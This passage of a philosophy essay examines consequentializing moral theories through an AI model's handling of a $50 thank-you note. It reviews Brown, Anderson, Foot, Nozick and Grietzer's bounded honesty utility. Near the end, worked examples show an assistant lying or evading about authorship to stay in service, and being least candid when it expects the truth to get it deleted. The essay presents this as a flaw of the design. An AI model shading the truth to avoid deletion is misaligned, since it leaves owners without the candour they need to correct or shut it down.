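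One of them arises when the assistant is uncertain. Suppose sending nothing is worth 0, and an ambiguous note has probability *p* of amounting to a wage. With a penalty of 8, sending the note is worth 5 − 8*p* on average, so the assistant sends it if *p* is below 0.625. With a penalty of 11, it sends the note only if *p* is below about 0.45. Both penalties match the parent's verdicts about clear cases, so the designer can't use those verdicts to choose between them. Schroeder adds that some theorists would reject the question. For a Kantian who judges an act by the principle the agent acts on, there may be no such thing as an act with a 40 per cent chance of meeting an obligation.

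A single scale also hides distinctions between wrong acts. Schroeder describes acts that are "better-but-wrong", such as a lawyer tricking a dying billionaire into leaving her fortune to a good cause. In a consequentialized ranking, the trick ranks at best just below the least good permissible act, next to giving slightly too little to charity. A deontologist may think these are very different failings that call for different responses afterwards.

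A model's starting point also matters in practice. Schroeder's example is the disability-adjusted life year, a measure that health economists use to compare treatments. The measure can account for how benefits are distributed, and its developer, Christopher Murray, cited much evidence that people care about this. He still left distribution out because the evidence conflicted and the reasons were contentious, so the simplest version became the default. A designer who starts with bank balances and adds a meaning only when everyone agrees on it will probably leave out most meanings, even though the mathematics doesn't require this.

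### Verdicts that no ranking matches

A pragmatic consequentializer also needs the restated theory to match the original everywhere, or the assistant will do the wrong thing in some cases. Brown argues that some theories can't be matched. In his model, a choice consists of an agent and a finite set of possible worlds, and a theory picks out which of those worlds the agent may bring about. He proves that exactly one complete ranking fits a theory if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

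- *Agent neutrality*: given the same set of worlds, the same ones are right for everyone.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one right option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is never right in any choice that includes x.

Abe and Bert violate agent neutrality. Agent-relative rankings fit their restriction, but Brown objects that too many do. Nobody has to choose between a breach as Abe ranks it and a breach as Bert ranks it, so we can order that pair however we like without changing any verdict. He concludes that there is then no single good that everyone should maximise. This is a serious problem for an earnest consequentializer who wanted to keep the slogan "maximise the good". But a designer needs just one reward that produces the right behaviour, so it doesn't matter to her that others would too.

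Dilemmas are harder for this view. Suppose the parent has promised the neighbour a payment "for your time" and has promised her daughter never to send him one. On a theory that forbids every broken promise, whatever she does is wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one highest-ranked option, which a consequentialist must count as right.

Dreier replies that any theory with such verdicts is implausible, so nobody needs to restate it. Brown agrees with him about dilemmas, and regards the result as good news for consequentialists because it shows that their view rules something out. Martin Peterson instead suggests a cyclic ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Every option then has something above it, so every option is wrong. This doesn't help a designer, because no reward function can fit a cycle, as with Maurice's three holidays.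 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same obstacle for a theory that ranks the acts themselves in a cycle, since no ranking of outcomes can match it if rankings must be transitive.

Another proposal is to leave some options unranked, so that none is at least as good as all the others. Brown responds with an analogy. Suppose you promise to show a tourist one of the most impressive sights in Britain and take her to Salisbury Cathedral. She later learns that Stonehenge and the cathedral can't be compared in impressiveness. Brown thinks she has no grounds for complaint, because no sight is more impressive than the cathedral. By the same reasoning, an option is one of the best if no other option is better, so a consequentialist has to permit it.

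The loss is smaller than it looks for the assistant, which has to choose some option, even if that option is to do nothing. A reward can give both broken promises large negative numbers while making one less bad, but it can't represent the fact that the less bad option is still wrong. If being wrong means that the parent owes somebody an apology, the designer can reward apologising afterwards, though the assistant's record must then include the broken promise.

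Dominance rules out theories that permit less than the best outcome. One such theory permits any outcome with at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. In Brown's example, an agent choosing between worlds with 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being may pick 100 or 120, but not 80, since 80 per cent of 120 is 96. Replacing the 120 with 60 makes 80 permissible, even though 100 is still available. The cake guest also violates Dominance when he takes the medium slice while the small one is still on the tray.

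Sen's comprehensive outcomes seem to get around this, because the medium slice from a tray of three is a different outcome from the medium slice from a tray of two. Brown rejects menu-relative values for the same reason he rejects agent-relative ones. But he also assumes that anyone could face any set of worlds, including worlds in which that person never existed, and he concedes that this may be uncharitable. If we allow only realistic choices, two people may never face the same world, and agent neutrality would exclude nothing. A complete world would also include what was on the tray, so the same world could never appear in two menus, and dominance would exclude nothing either. Brown's limits on restatement are therefore only as firm as our limits on splitting outcomes, which is another reason to want something like Broome's rule.

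### The charge of gimmickry

Robert Nozick and others think consequentializing is a trick. They object that the consequentializer takes another theory's judgments about which acts are wrong and then calls outcomes containing those acts bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how easily one can do the same with other theories. We can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory just by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. A theory on which right acts are those that accord with God's will can likewise absorb Kant's ethics, if God wills us to show respect. So being able to restate a theory in terms of outcomes is no evidence that outcomes are what matters.

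Notational and pragmatic consequentializers can admit all this. Dreier thinks the choice between the two wordings is arbitrary, and a designer can accept a gimmick if it works. Earnest consequentializers have to answer, and they do so by giving up the guarantee that the verdicts will match. They compare their judgments about acts with their judgments about which outcomes a person should prefer, and revise both until they cohere. Suppose a mother ought to turn her daughter in to the police, but also ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. An earnest consequentializer must give up one of these judgments and can't simply declare that outcome worse.

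They also need an independent reason for Abe to care more about his own promises, and for this they appeal to his special responsibility. Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, doubts that this responsibility can provide such a reason. He assumes that the worse an outcome is, the more disfavour it deserves. If my committing a murder is worse relative to me than someone else's committing one, then it deserves more of my disfavour. If I mustn't kill one person even to prevent fifty murders, it must deserve vastly more. Emet thinks this overestimates my importance.

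He adds that nobody makes the matching claim about good deeds. Suppose either you or Jane could help John, a stranger to you both, and Jane's help would do him slightly more good. If you insisted on helping him yourself, you would look like a "glory-monger". So the special responsibility has to apply to our wrongs but not our kindnesses, and consequentializers need to explain why. The objection seems weaker for the $50, since the neighbour did the parent a favour and she has a reason to thank him herself. But that reason comes from what happened between them, which is close to Emet's own view of restrictions. He thinks the best case for restrictions appeals to the dignity of the person we might wrong, or to our relationship with that person, and not to any special importance of the agent.

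### Which comes first, the wrong or the ranking

A moral theory restated in terms of outcomes can give all the right verdicts and still explain them backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued in the early twentieth century that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise. Christopher Howard made a related objection in 2021, using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. You shouldn't kill him, and the natural explanation is that he has a kind of value that makes it wrong to use him as a mere means. Howard thinks an earnest consequentializer has to replace this explanation with a preference for keeping your own hands clean.

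Portmore answers that a reason can come from the victim through a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with him on this point and calls Howard's inference fallacious, since A can derive from C through B. On this view, you owe the stranger respect, so you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't use him, and that is why killing him is wrong. Likewise, the parent owes the neighbour gratitude, so she ought to prefer an outcome in which she doesn't treat him as hired help, and that is why she shouldn't send the wage note.

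This answers the charge of selfishness, because the explanation now starts with the person the act affects. It also concedes a good deal, because if the parent already owes the neighbour gratitude, it is hard to see why the wrongness of the note should depend on which outcome the parent should prefer. Portmore can reply that theories differ in what they say makes an act right, not in what ultimately explains its rightness. That distinction keeps his theory consequentialist but gives a Kantian little reason to adopt the theory.

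Muñoz rejects consequentializing by questioning the motive for it. Philippa Foot and Paul Hurley question the idea that bringing about the best outcome can't be wrong. Muñoz is willing to grant that the idea is attractive, but he traces its appeal to the view that to act is simply to produce an outcome. If that is all an action is, only a bad outcome could make it wrong. We don't think of belief this way. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the excellent results don't mean you should believe it, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts. Actions, too, might be responses to something, such as a promise or a favour.

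Muñoz then argues that consequentializers can't keep this picture. Imagine a villain who can make people vanish by willing it. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and he saves them by making a sixth vanish. In another, all six are about to vanish, he can save either the five or the one, and he saves the five. The effects are the same, but in the first case he kills someone and in the second he lets someone die. If acting is only producing outcomes, nothing makes the first act worse. A consequentializer may reply that the first act's broad outcome includes a killing, but this presupposes a difference between killing and letting die that has to come from something other than the outcomes.

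He applies the argument to acts that differ in what they express, and it fits the undelivered note exactly. The broad outcomes of the gift and the wage differ only because one note already expressed gratitude and the other didn't. Anyone who accepts this admits that an act can be better or worse because of what it expresses, and can no longer find it obvious that outcomes are the only reasons for action. This looks like a good argument against the earnest consequentializer, but it doesn't apply to the designer, who never claimed to find that idea about reasons compelling.

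The designer does have a related problem when circumstances change. Suppose the neighbour starts minding children for a living and tells the parent that he would now rather have a wage. An assistant with a fixed penalty of 8 for "send as wage" will keep sending him gifts. To correct the penalty, the designer has to know that the wage was wrong because it treated a friendly favour as hired work, and that the minding is now hired work. She knew the reason for the penalty when she wrote the ranking, but she can't recover it from the numbers.

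## The view that meaning comes before the value of outcomes

Some philosophers think ethics has to begin with reasons like the one behind the penalty for the wage note. In their view, the parent can tell which outcomes involving her neighbour are better only because she already cares about him in a particular way.

### Different ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) develops this idea into a theory of rational action. Anderson holds that something is valuable when it makes sense for someone to value it, and that people value things in many ways. We love our children, respect strangers, admire a painting and use a hammer. These attitudes differ in kind as well as in strength, so a large amount of one can't replace another. If the parent raised the wage from $50 to $200, she would show that she valued the neighbour's services very highly, but she still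 wouldn't have thanked him as a friend.

Each way of valuing has its own standards for what we notice, feel, want and do. In *Making Sense of Value*, Piper (1996) imagines parents who are proud when their children do well but feel only regret or indifference when the children are in danger. She thinks we couldn't say these parents value their children at all.

On Anderson's theory, an act is rational when it adequately expresses a sensible attitude towards the people and things it concerns. Shared norms determine which acts express an attitude adequately. To honour someone, for instance, we have to do something that our society counts as honouring, such as applauding her or treating her with deference. The past matters too. In Anderson's example, it makes sense to cherish an ugly bracelet from a friend while the friendship lasts and to stop if the two of you become enemies, although the bracelet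 hasn't changed.

On this view, consequences still matter. A parent who cares about her neighbour will want to know whether a gift of money would embarrass him, and if she doesn't bother to find out, she hasn't shown much care. But her attitude towards him comes first and determines which consequences matter. His embarrassment counts against the gift because he is a friend who did her a favour. A professional childminder nearby may be sorry to have lost an afternoon's work, but that doesn't affect how the parent should thank her neighbour.

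Piper accepts much of this but objects to the role of shared norms. Anderson claims that people can value something in a particular way only if their society has norms for valuing it that way. Piper's counterexample is a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to an expensive dinner and gives her what looks like a ring box. Inside is a ceramic pin with a clown's face. Perhaps he meant to offer himself as the clown, or to ask that they keep their sense of humour. He clearly values her, but he has failed to show it in a way she can recognise. Piper adds that people sometimes feel a gratitude that no words or gestures could express. If valuing required conforming to a norm, such gratitude would be impossible, and it would be hard to explain why people invent new ways of saying thank you.

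Anderson accepts that a society may lack the norms its members need, and says they should then invent some. Piper infers that the attitude can exist before the norm. She seems right, but her objection is about what people feel, so Anderson's theory can still hold as an account of what acts express. For example, the parent may be deeply grateful and still send a note that any of her neighbors would mistake for a pay slip.

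Shared norms can also express contempt. Suppose the families on the street give each other presents for favours but always pay the one immigrant family, whom they see as servants. A wage note to that family follows the local norm. Anderson's safeguard is that an attitude makes sense only if people would endorse it from a common point of view, reached by exchanging reasons. A 1995 review of her book *Value in Ethics and Economics* in the journal *Hypatia* argues that this safeguard can't rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies. A designer who scored notes by people's reactions would have the same trouble, since the family may have learned to expect nothing better.

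### Whether outcomes have value of their own

Anderson also argues that consequentialism is incoherent. Her target is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) calls a fundamental form of consequentialism, on which an act is right or wrong solely because of how the intrinsic value of its consequences compares with that of the alternatives. Her argument has six steps:

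1. Something has intrinsic value if it makes sense to care about it directly.
2. It makes sense to care directly about people, animals and things.
3. It makes sense to care about a state of affairs only because of the people, animals and things in it.
4. So states of affairs have only extrinsic value, which they get from something else.
5. Consequentialists tell us to maximise the value of states of affairs because they think that states of affairs, and nothing else, have intrinsic value.
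6. So consequentialists tell us to maximise something that lacks the kind of value that was supposed to justify maximising it.

In the $50 case, it is good that somebody thanked the neighbour, but only because the neighbour matters. If he didn't, there would be no point in wanting one more neighbour to be thanked. Step 3 of the argument may be too strong, since in one passage Anderson makes this claim only about "most" states of affairs. A consequentialist could then try to build a ranking from the exceptions.

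A better reply is to reject step 5. A consequentialist can say that the neighbour himself has intrinsic value, and that we respond to his value by bringing about states of affairs that are good for him. Similarly, a doctor can coherently try to cure as many patients as possible because she cares about them, without thinking that a high number of cures is valuable apart from the patients.

One can also accept step 5 and deny step 3. Tucker, in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, holds that only concrete states of affairs, or facts, have intrinsic value. He distinguishes them from the abstract states that philosophers use to model lives and projects, and warns against confusing a model of a good with the good itself. On a view like this, the fact that the parent thanked her neighbour could be good in itself, while the entry "thanked = 1" in the assistant's record would only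 model it.

These replies defeat the charge of incoherence, but a consequentialist who grants that people have intrinsic value still has to explain why we should always respond to it by producing good states of affairs. *A Distinction in Value* argues that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, as the bracelet is because of who gave it. It also argues that states of affairs involving such things get their value from the things themselves, and that philosophers resist this largely because they wrongly assume that the proper responses to value are preferring and promoting. The doctor's attitude suits medicine but is a strange model for friendship. If the parent insulted her neighbour so that two other families would thank theirs properly, she would promote gratitude on the street without showing him any.

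### Foot on good states of affairs

Anderson's argument assumes that we know what it means to call one outcome better than another. In 1985, Philippa Foot doubted that we know this before we have any moral views. When people call a state of affairs good, they usually mean that it is good for someone. Leopards' speed is good for leopards and bad for gazelles, but it is hard to say what would make it simply good. Adding "from a moral point of view" doesn't help, because consequentialists and their opponents disagree about what that point of view is.

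Foot accepts that we can sensibly call it a good thing that rescuers averted a disaster. When we do, we speak as benevolent people, since benevolence aims at the good of others. But other virtues have other aims. Justice requires us to give people what we owe them, and a just person doesn't first ask whether repaying a debt would lead to a better state of affairs. Foot concludes that "the best state of affairs" has a place within morality, where it describes what benevolence aims at, and that consequentialists mistake it for an outside standard for judging every virtue.

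If the assistant offered the neighbour $50 on Monday, justice requires the parent to pay him. If it made no offer, gratitude calls for thanks, and the question for benevolence is whether the money would do him any good. To say which outcome is best overall, a designer must already have decided how far justice limits benevolence, which she had hoped to settle by ranking the outcomes.

James Dreier avoids this difficulty because by "the best outcome" he means little more than the outcome to choose. Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, notes that Dreier accepts that doing what is best is always permissible, but doesn't claim that the goodness of outcomes explains why acts are right. This is a fair answer to Foot if her complaint is that the phrase has no meaning. But it also grants most of what she wanted, because a ranking built from our views about justice can't give us an independent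 reason to revise those views.

Hurley doubts that the idea about permissibility favours outcomes. When we say that nobody can go wrong by doing what is best, we may mean the best action, the one that good reasons support most strongly. He proposes that we evaluate actions and reasons directly, and treat consequentialism as one theory about which actions are best. The parent can then say that the gift is the better act because she owes her neighbour thanks, without first comparing two versions of the world.

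### Wanting to thank someone

The step from actions to outcomes can still seem inevitable, because anyone who acts must be trying to bring something about. Hurley (2017), in *Consequentialism and the Standard Story of Action*, traces this thought to a theory of action that philosophers have treated as the default since the work of Donald Davidson and Carl Hempel in the 1960s. If you ask why I flipped a switch, the theory's answer is that I desired that the room be light and believed that flipping the switch would make it so. Hurley finds three commitments in this account:

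- An agent's desires and beliefs supply the reasons for every intentional action.
- We can put these desires and beliefs in the form "that such-and-such is the case".
- What they are about is always a state of affairs, which a belief is meant to fit and a desire is meant to bring about.

Together, these commitments imply that every reason to act is a reason to bring about a state of affairs. It is then natural to rank states of affairs by desirability and judge actions by that ranking. So anyone who accepts the default theory is close to accepting consequentialism before considering any moral question. T. M. Scanlon rejects the commitment about desires and beliefs as reasons, several interpreters of Elizabeth Anscombe reject the one about their form, and Hurley rejects the one about states of affairs. He argues that the inference fails if any of these challenges succeeds.

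A desire to go for a walk looks like a counterexample, since it is a desire to do something. Defenders of the theory reinterpret it as a desire for a state of affairs in which I go for a walk. Hurley, in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, replies that "bringing about" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, whenever I do anything, I bring it about that I do it. In the strong sense, I bring about a state of affairs only if I act in order to produce it, as when I donate to famine relief to prevent a famine. Someone who keeps a promise out of respect for the other person brings it about that she keeps it only in the weak sense, because she isn't acting in order to produce a state of affairs in which the promise is kept.

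The difference matters when the parent delegates. If she wants the neighbour to receive warm thanks, the assistant can replace her message with its own, but if she wants to thank him, it has to send something that counts as her thanks. A defender of the default theory can say that she desires the state of affairs in which *she* thanks him, which correctly rules out the substitute too. But she wants that state of affairs because she already has a reason to thank him, so this translation faces the same difficulty as Portmore's appeal to preferences.

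### Nozick's symbolic utility

Robert Nozick took a position between these views and ordinary decision theory. He wanted to count what an act means while still giving every act a number to maximise. In the lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) describes principles as ways of grouping actions so that we treat them alike. His 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality* adds that one action in such a group can stand for the rest. For someone on a diet, one biscuit can stand for every biscuit to come, even if eating it won't make her eat the next. The *symbolic utility* of an act is the value it takes from what it stands for. The assistant's one undiscovered substitution could have symbolic disutility because it could stand for treating other people's words as disposable, even if the assistant never does it again.

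Nozick proposes that a rational agent should maximise *decision-value*, which is a weighted sum:

DV(A) = w₁ × CEU(A) + w₂ × EEU(A) + w₃ × SU(A)

CEU is *causal expected utility*, the probability-weighted average utility of what act A would bring about. EEU is *evidential expected utility*, the average utility we should expect on learning that the agent did A. CEU and EEU differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. SU is *symbolic utility*. The weights represent how much each consideration counts.

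We can try the formula on the note that the payment app never delivers. The gift and the wage have the same effects, so let CEU be 5 for both. Let EEU be 5 for the gift but 3 for the wage, because writing a wage note is a sign that the parent will neglect the friendship later. Let SU be 4 for the gift and −6 for the wage. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3,

DV(gift) = 2.5 + 1 + 1.2 = 4.7

DV(wage) = 2.5 + 0.6 − 1.8 = 1.3

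The gift note scores higher even though the neighbour will never see either note. But the assistant would send the wage note if it produced more than about 4.9 points of other benefits, since each point adds 0.7 to the total by raising both CEU and EEU. Anderson would object to treating the attitude the parent owes her neighbour as one term in a sum, to be weighed against benefits, because she thinks that attitude determines what counts as a benefit here.

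Expected utility is an average, so a gamble can't be worth less than its worst prize or more than its best. Nozick doubts that symbolic utility follows this rule. He suggests, for instance, that certainty may have a symbolic value of its own, so that raising a chance from 90 to 100 per cent matters more than raising it from 80 to 90. The rule can fail more severely in the $50 example. Suppose the parent tosses a coin to decide between the two notes. By the usual arithmetic, the toss has a symbolic utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1. But tossing a coin over whether to treat someone as a friend or as hired help suggests that she doesn't care which he is. The toss could therefore have a symbolic utility of −8, which is lower than any weighted average of 4 and −6.

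*Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility* (2008) connects symbolic utility to the foundations of decision theory. In 1926 Frank Ramsey showed how to measure a person's utilities by offering her bets on *ethically neutral* propositions, whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself. If she doesn't mind which of two prizes goes with heads and which with tails, she must think the coin equally likely to land either way, so we can use the coin to compare other prizes. The method fails if she cares about the coin itself, as the neighbour might if he learned of the toss. The 2008 paper compares symbolic utility to propositions that aren't ethically neutral, and argues that it is part of the apparatus theorists use to construct expected utility and can't be reduced to expected utility.

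A consequentializer can make the arithmetic work again by treating "tossed a coin over him" as an outcome that is certain and worth −8. That seems fair here, because the toss is insulting whichever way the coin lands. But if we do the same for every gamble, including those that express nothing, expected utility theory no longer rules out any choice between gambles, just as transitivity ruled out none of Maurice's preferences once we distinguished six outcomes.

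### Matching, explaining and guiding

Foot and Anderson mainly deny that a ranking of outcomes could explain why acts are right. Someone could accept their arguments and still write down a ranking that matched the verdicts about which acts are right. But Anderson's pluralism makes such a match harder. She thinks it makes no sense to maximise the value of incommensurable goods, and that when two very different acts both express an attitude adequately, reason permits either.

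Suppose the parent could thank her neighbour by cooking him dinner or by sending a drawing from the child, and either would be fine. A reward function can permit both by giving each 5 points. Now she finds a good bottle of wine to go with the dinner. Dinner with wine is better than plain dinner, so it must score more, say 5.1. But then it also scores more than the drawing, so the reward function no longer permits the drawing, even though sending it would still be fine. When all three options are available, she judges the drawing right and plain dinner wrong, but when there is no wine, she judges plain dinner right. These verdicts violate Brown's dominance condition. A designer could accept the mismatch between the reward and her verdicts, since any option the assistant picks will be acceptable. It matters more to someone who claims that the ranking is a correct account of what the parent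 ought to do.

Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, argues that matching also fails for verdicts that depend on an agent's reasons. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee out of self-interest. A virtuous customer also pays, but because she owes the money. Both perform the same type of act, so a ranking based only on acts gives them the same verdict. Aristotle would say that only the customer acts justly, and Kant would ask whether she acts from duty. A consequentializer can include reasons in outcomes and rank "paid because she owed it" above "paid because it suited him". Hurley accepts that this restores the match, but he thinks the resulting theory merely copies the original and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

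A copy would satisfy a designer who only wants the right behaviour, but she would have to record reasons as well as acts. Neither the balances nor the wording of the note contains those reasons. She would also have to decide whose reasons matter. If the note expresses the parent's gratitude, the parent's reasons for wanting to send it may be the relevant ones, not the assistant's.

A ranking can also fail to guide someone deciding what to do. In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley uses Anderson's example of voting. Suppose the better candidate's victory is worth a million points and one ballot has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Voting then has an expected value of 0.1 points, so a citizen who would lose 1 point by walking to the polling station should stay at home. Outcome-centred theorists can add that society benefits if people believe they have a duty to vote,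 so we should encourage that belief. Hurley objects that the citizen wanted to know whether she had a good reason to vote, and this gives her only a reason to encourage people to believe they have one.

A broader ranking could give her points for doing her part as a citizen, but only if its designer already believed that citizens have a reason to vote. The same is true of gratitude. A designer might find that neighbours get on better when they feel they owe each other thanks, and reward the assistant for maintaining that feeling. The reward would be the same whether or not the parent owed her neighbour anything, and she still wouldn't know whether she did.

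## The view that value belongs to practices and the manner of acting

A parent who is already her neighbour's friend seldom needs a theory to know that she owes him thanks. Thanking him is part of being his friend, just as checking a proof is part of doing mathematics. In his essay in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer takes activities like these as his model of rational action. He argues that rational people fit their actions to practices, which are shared activities with their own standards of doing them well, rather than aiming at final goals. Anderson would explain the parent's thanks by the attitude they express, whereas Grietzer is more interested in how one good act within a friendship leads to others.

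### Chess for candy

Grietzer takes the idea of a practice from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who would rather have candy. The child gets 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, which MacIntyre makes difficult but possible. The child plays to win, but as long as candy is her only reason to play, she also has a good reason to cheat whenever nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes she will eventually play for what chess itself offers, such as the exercise of strategic imagination, which she would not get by cheating.

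The candy a child gets for winning at chess rewards the end result, so it is the same whether the child wins fairly or cheats without being caught. MacIntyre calls the candy an *external* good of chess, because the child could get it in other ways. The skill and enjoyment of playing well are *internal* goods, which nobody can get without playing chess or something very like it.

MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity that a society has established. People achieve its internal goods by trying to meet its standards of excellence, which partly define the activity. In doing so, they extend their own abilities and "human conceptions of the ends and goods involved". These changing conceptions are awkward for a designer of rewards, because a score for good friendship set today fixes something that friends expect to understand better later.

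Practitioners can't set the standards however they like, though. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains, a beginner at chess has to let other players judge her, and she can't become a grandmaster just by saying she is one. Experienced players can help change the standards, and the rules of chess have changed over time. MacIntyre also thinks a practice needs virtues such as honesty and justice, since players who lie about each other's games can't teach each other anything. He is vague about which activities count as practices, but he includes chess and farming and excludes tic-tac-toe and planting turnips. Sending $50 is probably not a practice itself but part of friendship, as planting turnips is part of farming.

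### Good acts that lead to more good acts

It is hard to say what a mathematician's work contributes to her living well. If we value the work only as an exercise of reason, we treat it as a ritual, although she is trying to advance mathematics. But if we value it only for its results, each proof is valuable only for the sake of later proofs, and we have trouble finding the good anywhere. Grietzer asks what the good of mathematics could be if it is not working on mathematics.

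His answer relies on Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many qualities that mathematics can have, such as elegance, rigour and strong theorems. He observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to later work with the others, and that the best work is part of a larger development that keeps leading to more good mathematics. Grietzer generalises this into a requirement he calls the *material efficacy condition*. A practice has a real standard of excellence only if its most excellent actions are also roughly the ones that do most to bring about further excellence.

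If mathematics meets this condition, a mathematician seldom has to choose between doing excellent mathematics and promoting it. The condition compares only mathematical actions, so it doesn't matter that robbing a bank to fund an institute might do more for the subject. It holds only in ordinary circumstances. As an exception, Grietzer gives the example of a billionaire who promises $100 billion to research mathematics if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would then do more for mathematics than any theorem, without being excellent mathematics.

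Friendship seems to meet the condition too. Warm thanks make it easier for the neighbour to ask a favour in return, which gives both families another chance to be kind. Grietzer summarises the pattern as "promote x x-ingly", which rules out insulting one neighbour to teach other families gratitude.

Bad practices can also sustain themselves. In the earlier example, families on a street exchange presents but always pay the one immigrant family. Children on the street learn from each wage note to write the next one, so the practice promotes contempt through contemptuous acts. Grietzer accepts that some forms of "anti-excellence" can sustain themselves this way, and he treats his condition as necessary but not sufficient for excellence. Something else must therefore distinguish friendship from contempt. MacIntyre expects people within a tradition to argue about how to improve it, but that does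 little to help the immigrant family if nobody lets them take part.

Grietzer's condition changes how we should treat evidence that a valued thing is useful. He thinks such evidence shows that the thing belongs to a flourishing whole, in which one kind of excellence supports another. For example, people who defend quantum physics often mention the technology it made possible, but they don't mean that the physics is worth only as much as the technology. A consequentialist may draw the opposite conclusion and suspect that, if friendship makes people healthier, health was what mattered all along. Grietzer's view fairly describes how people defend the things they care about, but a consequentialist can still ask why a network of things that are useful to one another should be anything more than useful.

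### Totals outside the practice

Grietzer argues against adding up excellent acts and maximising the total, because a quantity like "aggregate philosophical excellence" soon loses its meaning outside philosophy. If Aristotle's work is among the greatest, should we fill the universe with separate civilisations that each reproduce classical Greek philosophy? If not, is that because repetition counts for less, because longer traditions count for more, or because early work is valuable mainly for what it leads to? Grietzer thinks any answer would be arbitrary. A philosopher at work doesn't need one, because she only has to compare the ways her own work might affect her tradition. Similarly, the parent can ask whether a dinner or a drawing would do more for this friendship without knowing how to count friendships across the universe.

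The argument is less convincing for people who have to choose between practices. A foundation with money for only one of two isolated schools of philosophy has to compare them somehow, and its trustees can't do so just by writing good philosophy. But their difficulty doesn't prove that a total exists, and they might choose well without one.

People who care about the future of a practice also have a practical reason to promote it only by its own methods. Scientists who want others to accept a theory usually publish research, although they could use propaganda or bribes. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud* for the claim that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably use dishonest methods. A scientist who submits her work for review gives her colleagues a chance to find her mistakes, but if she bribes the journal, she removes that check.

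### A utility function in two parts

Mathematicians can stay within mathematics, but honesty has no subject matter of its own, since people can be honest or dishonest in anything they do. Grietzer calls qualities like honesty and kindness *adverbial practices*, because they concern how we carry out all our other activities. He proposed a utility function for them in *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* (2023), on the online forum LessWrong, and kept it in the 2026 essay. For honesty, an agent considering an act *a* would maximise

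U(a) = f(honesty of a) + g(expected total honesty of the agent's later acts, given a)

Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. The agent therefore cares about being honest in future, but future honesty can outweigh only a small loss of honesty now.

Suppose the assistant wrote the thank-you note at the parent's request, and the neighbour asks whether the parent wrote it herself. If the assistant admits that it wrote the note and that the parent never read it, she will be embarrassed and give it little to do afterwards. If it admits only that it wrote the note, she will keep using it. If it lies and says that she wrote every word, she will let it handle all her correspondence for years, and it will deal honestly with thousands of people.

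In this example with invented numbers, the honesty of the present act scores up to 10 points. A total *H* of later honesty scores g(H) = 3H/(H + 50) points, which stays below 3 however large *H* becomes.

| | Honesty now | Total later honesty, H | g(H) | Two-part utility | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the whole truth | 9 | 100 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 109 |
| Is slightly less candid | 8.5 | 700 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 708.5 |
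| Lies | 1 | 1,450 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1,451 |

An agent that only adds up honest acts would lie. The two-part agent would reject the lie even if it led to a million honest conversations, because the total could never reach 1 + 3 = 4. But it accepts the small compromise, giving up half a point of honesty now for 0.8 points later.

The agent doesn't lie in the original design because the limit on later honesty is low. If we multiply *g* by 100, the lie scores 1 + 290 = 291, the compromise 288.5 and the whole truth 209, so the agent lies. With the original limit, the design also avoids a problem that consequentializers had with time, in which an assistant insulted the neighbour today to avoid insulting him twice later. Grietzer suggests a fuller version could add another part for the future honesty of other agents.

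A drawback of the function is that an agent has little to gain from compromising on honesty if it already expects a long and honest future, but a lot to gain if it expects to be switched off. If the whole truth would lead the parent to delete the assistant, then *g* is 0 and the truth scores 9. An evasive answer that rates 6.5 for honesty but keeps the assistant in service scores 6.5 + 2.8 = 9.3. The assistant would therefore be least candid when it expected the truth to get it deleted, which is when its owner most needs candour. A designer could reduce this effect by lowering the limit on *g*, but the agent would then give less weight to staying honest in the future.

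### From what a utility function can express to what an agent will learn

Grietzer concedes that we can describe such an agent as maximising expected utility. He also accepts that we can rewrite any policy as a utility function, so he can't define a consequentialist as an agent that has one. Instead, he calls an agent a consequentialist if its utility would hardly change when we change only whether it performs the act and hold the rest of the world's history fixed.

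To apply this test to the lie, we keep the later total at 1,450 and replace the lie with the whole truth. The plain sum rises from 1,451 to 1,459, about half a per cent, while the two-part utility roughly triples, from 3.9 to 11.9. By this definition, the designer who gave the wage note a large penalty was not building a consequentialist agent either, although she used a consequentializer's method.

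Grietzer and a pragmatic consequentializer could therefore agree about every number in the table and still disagree about which values an agent is likely to learn and keep. Grietzer calls these values *natural*. He has no exact definition, but he expects natural values to be stable, simple to specify, easy to learn, and likely to emerge in different cultures.

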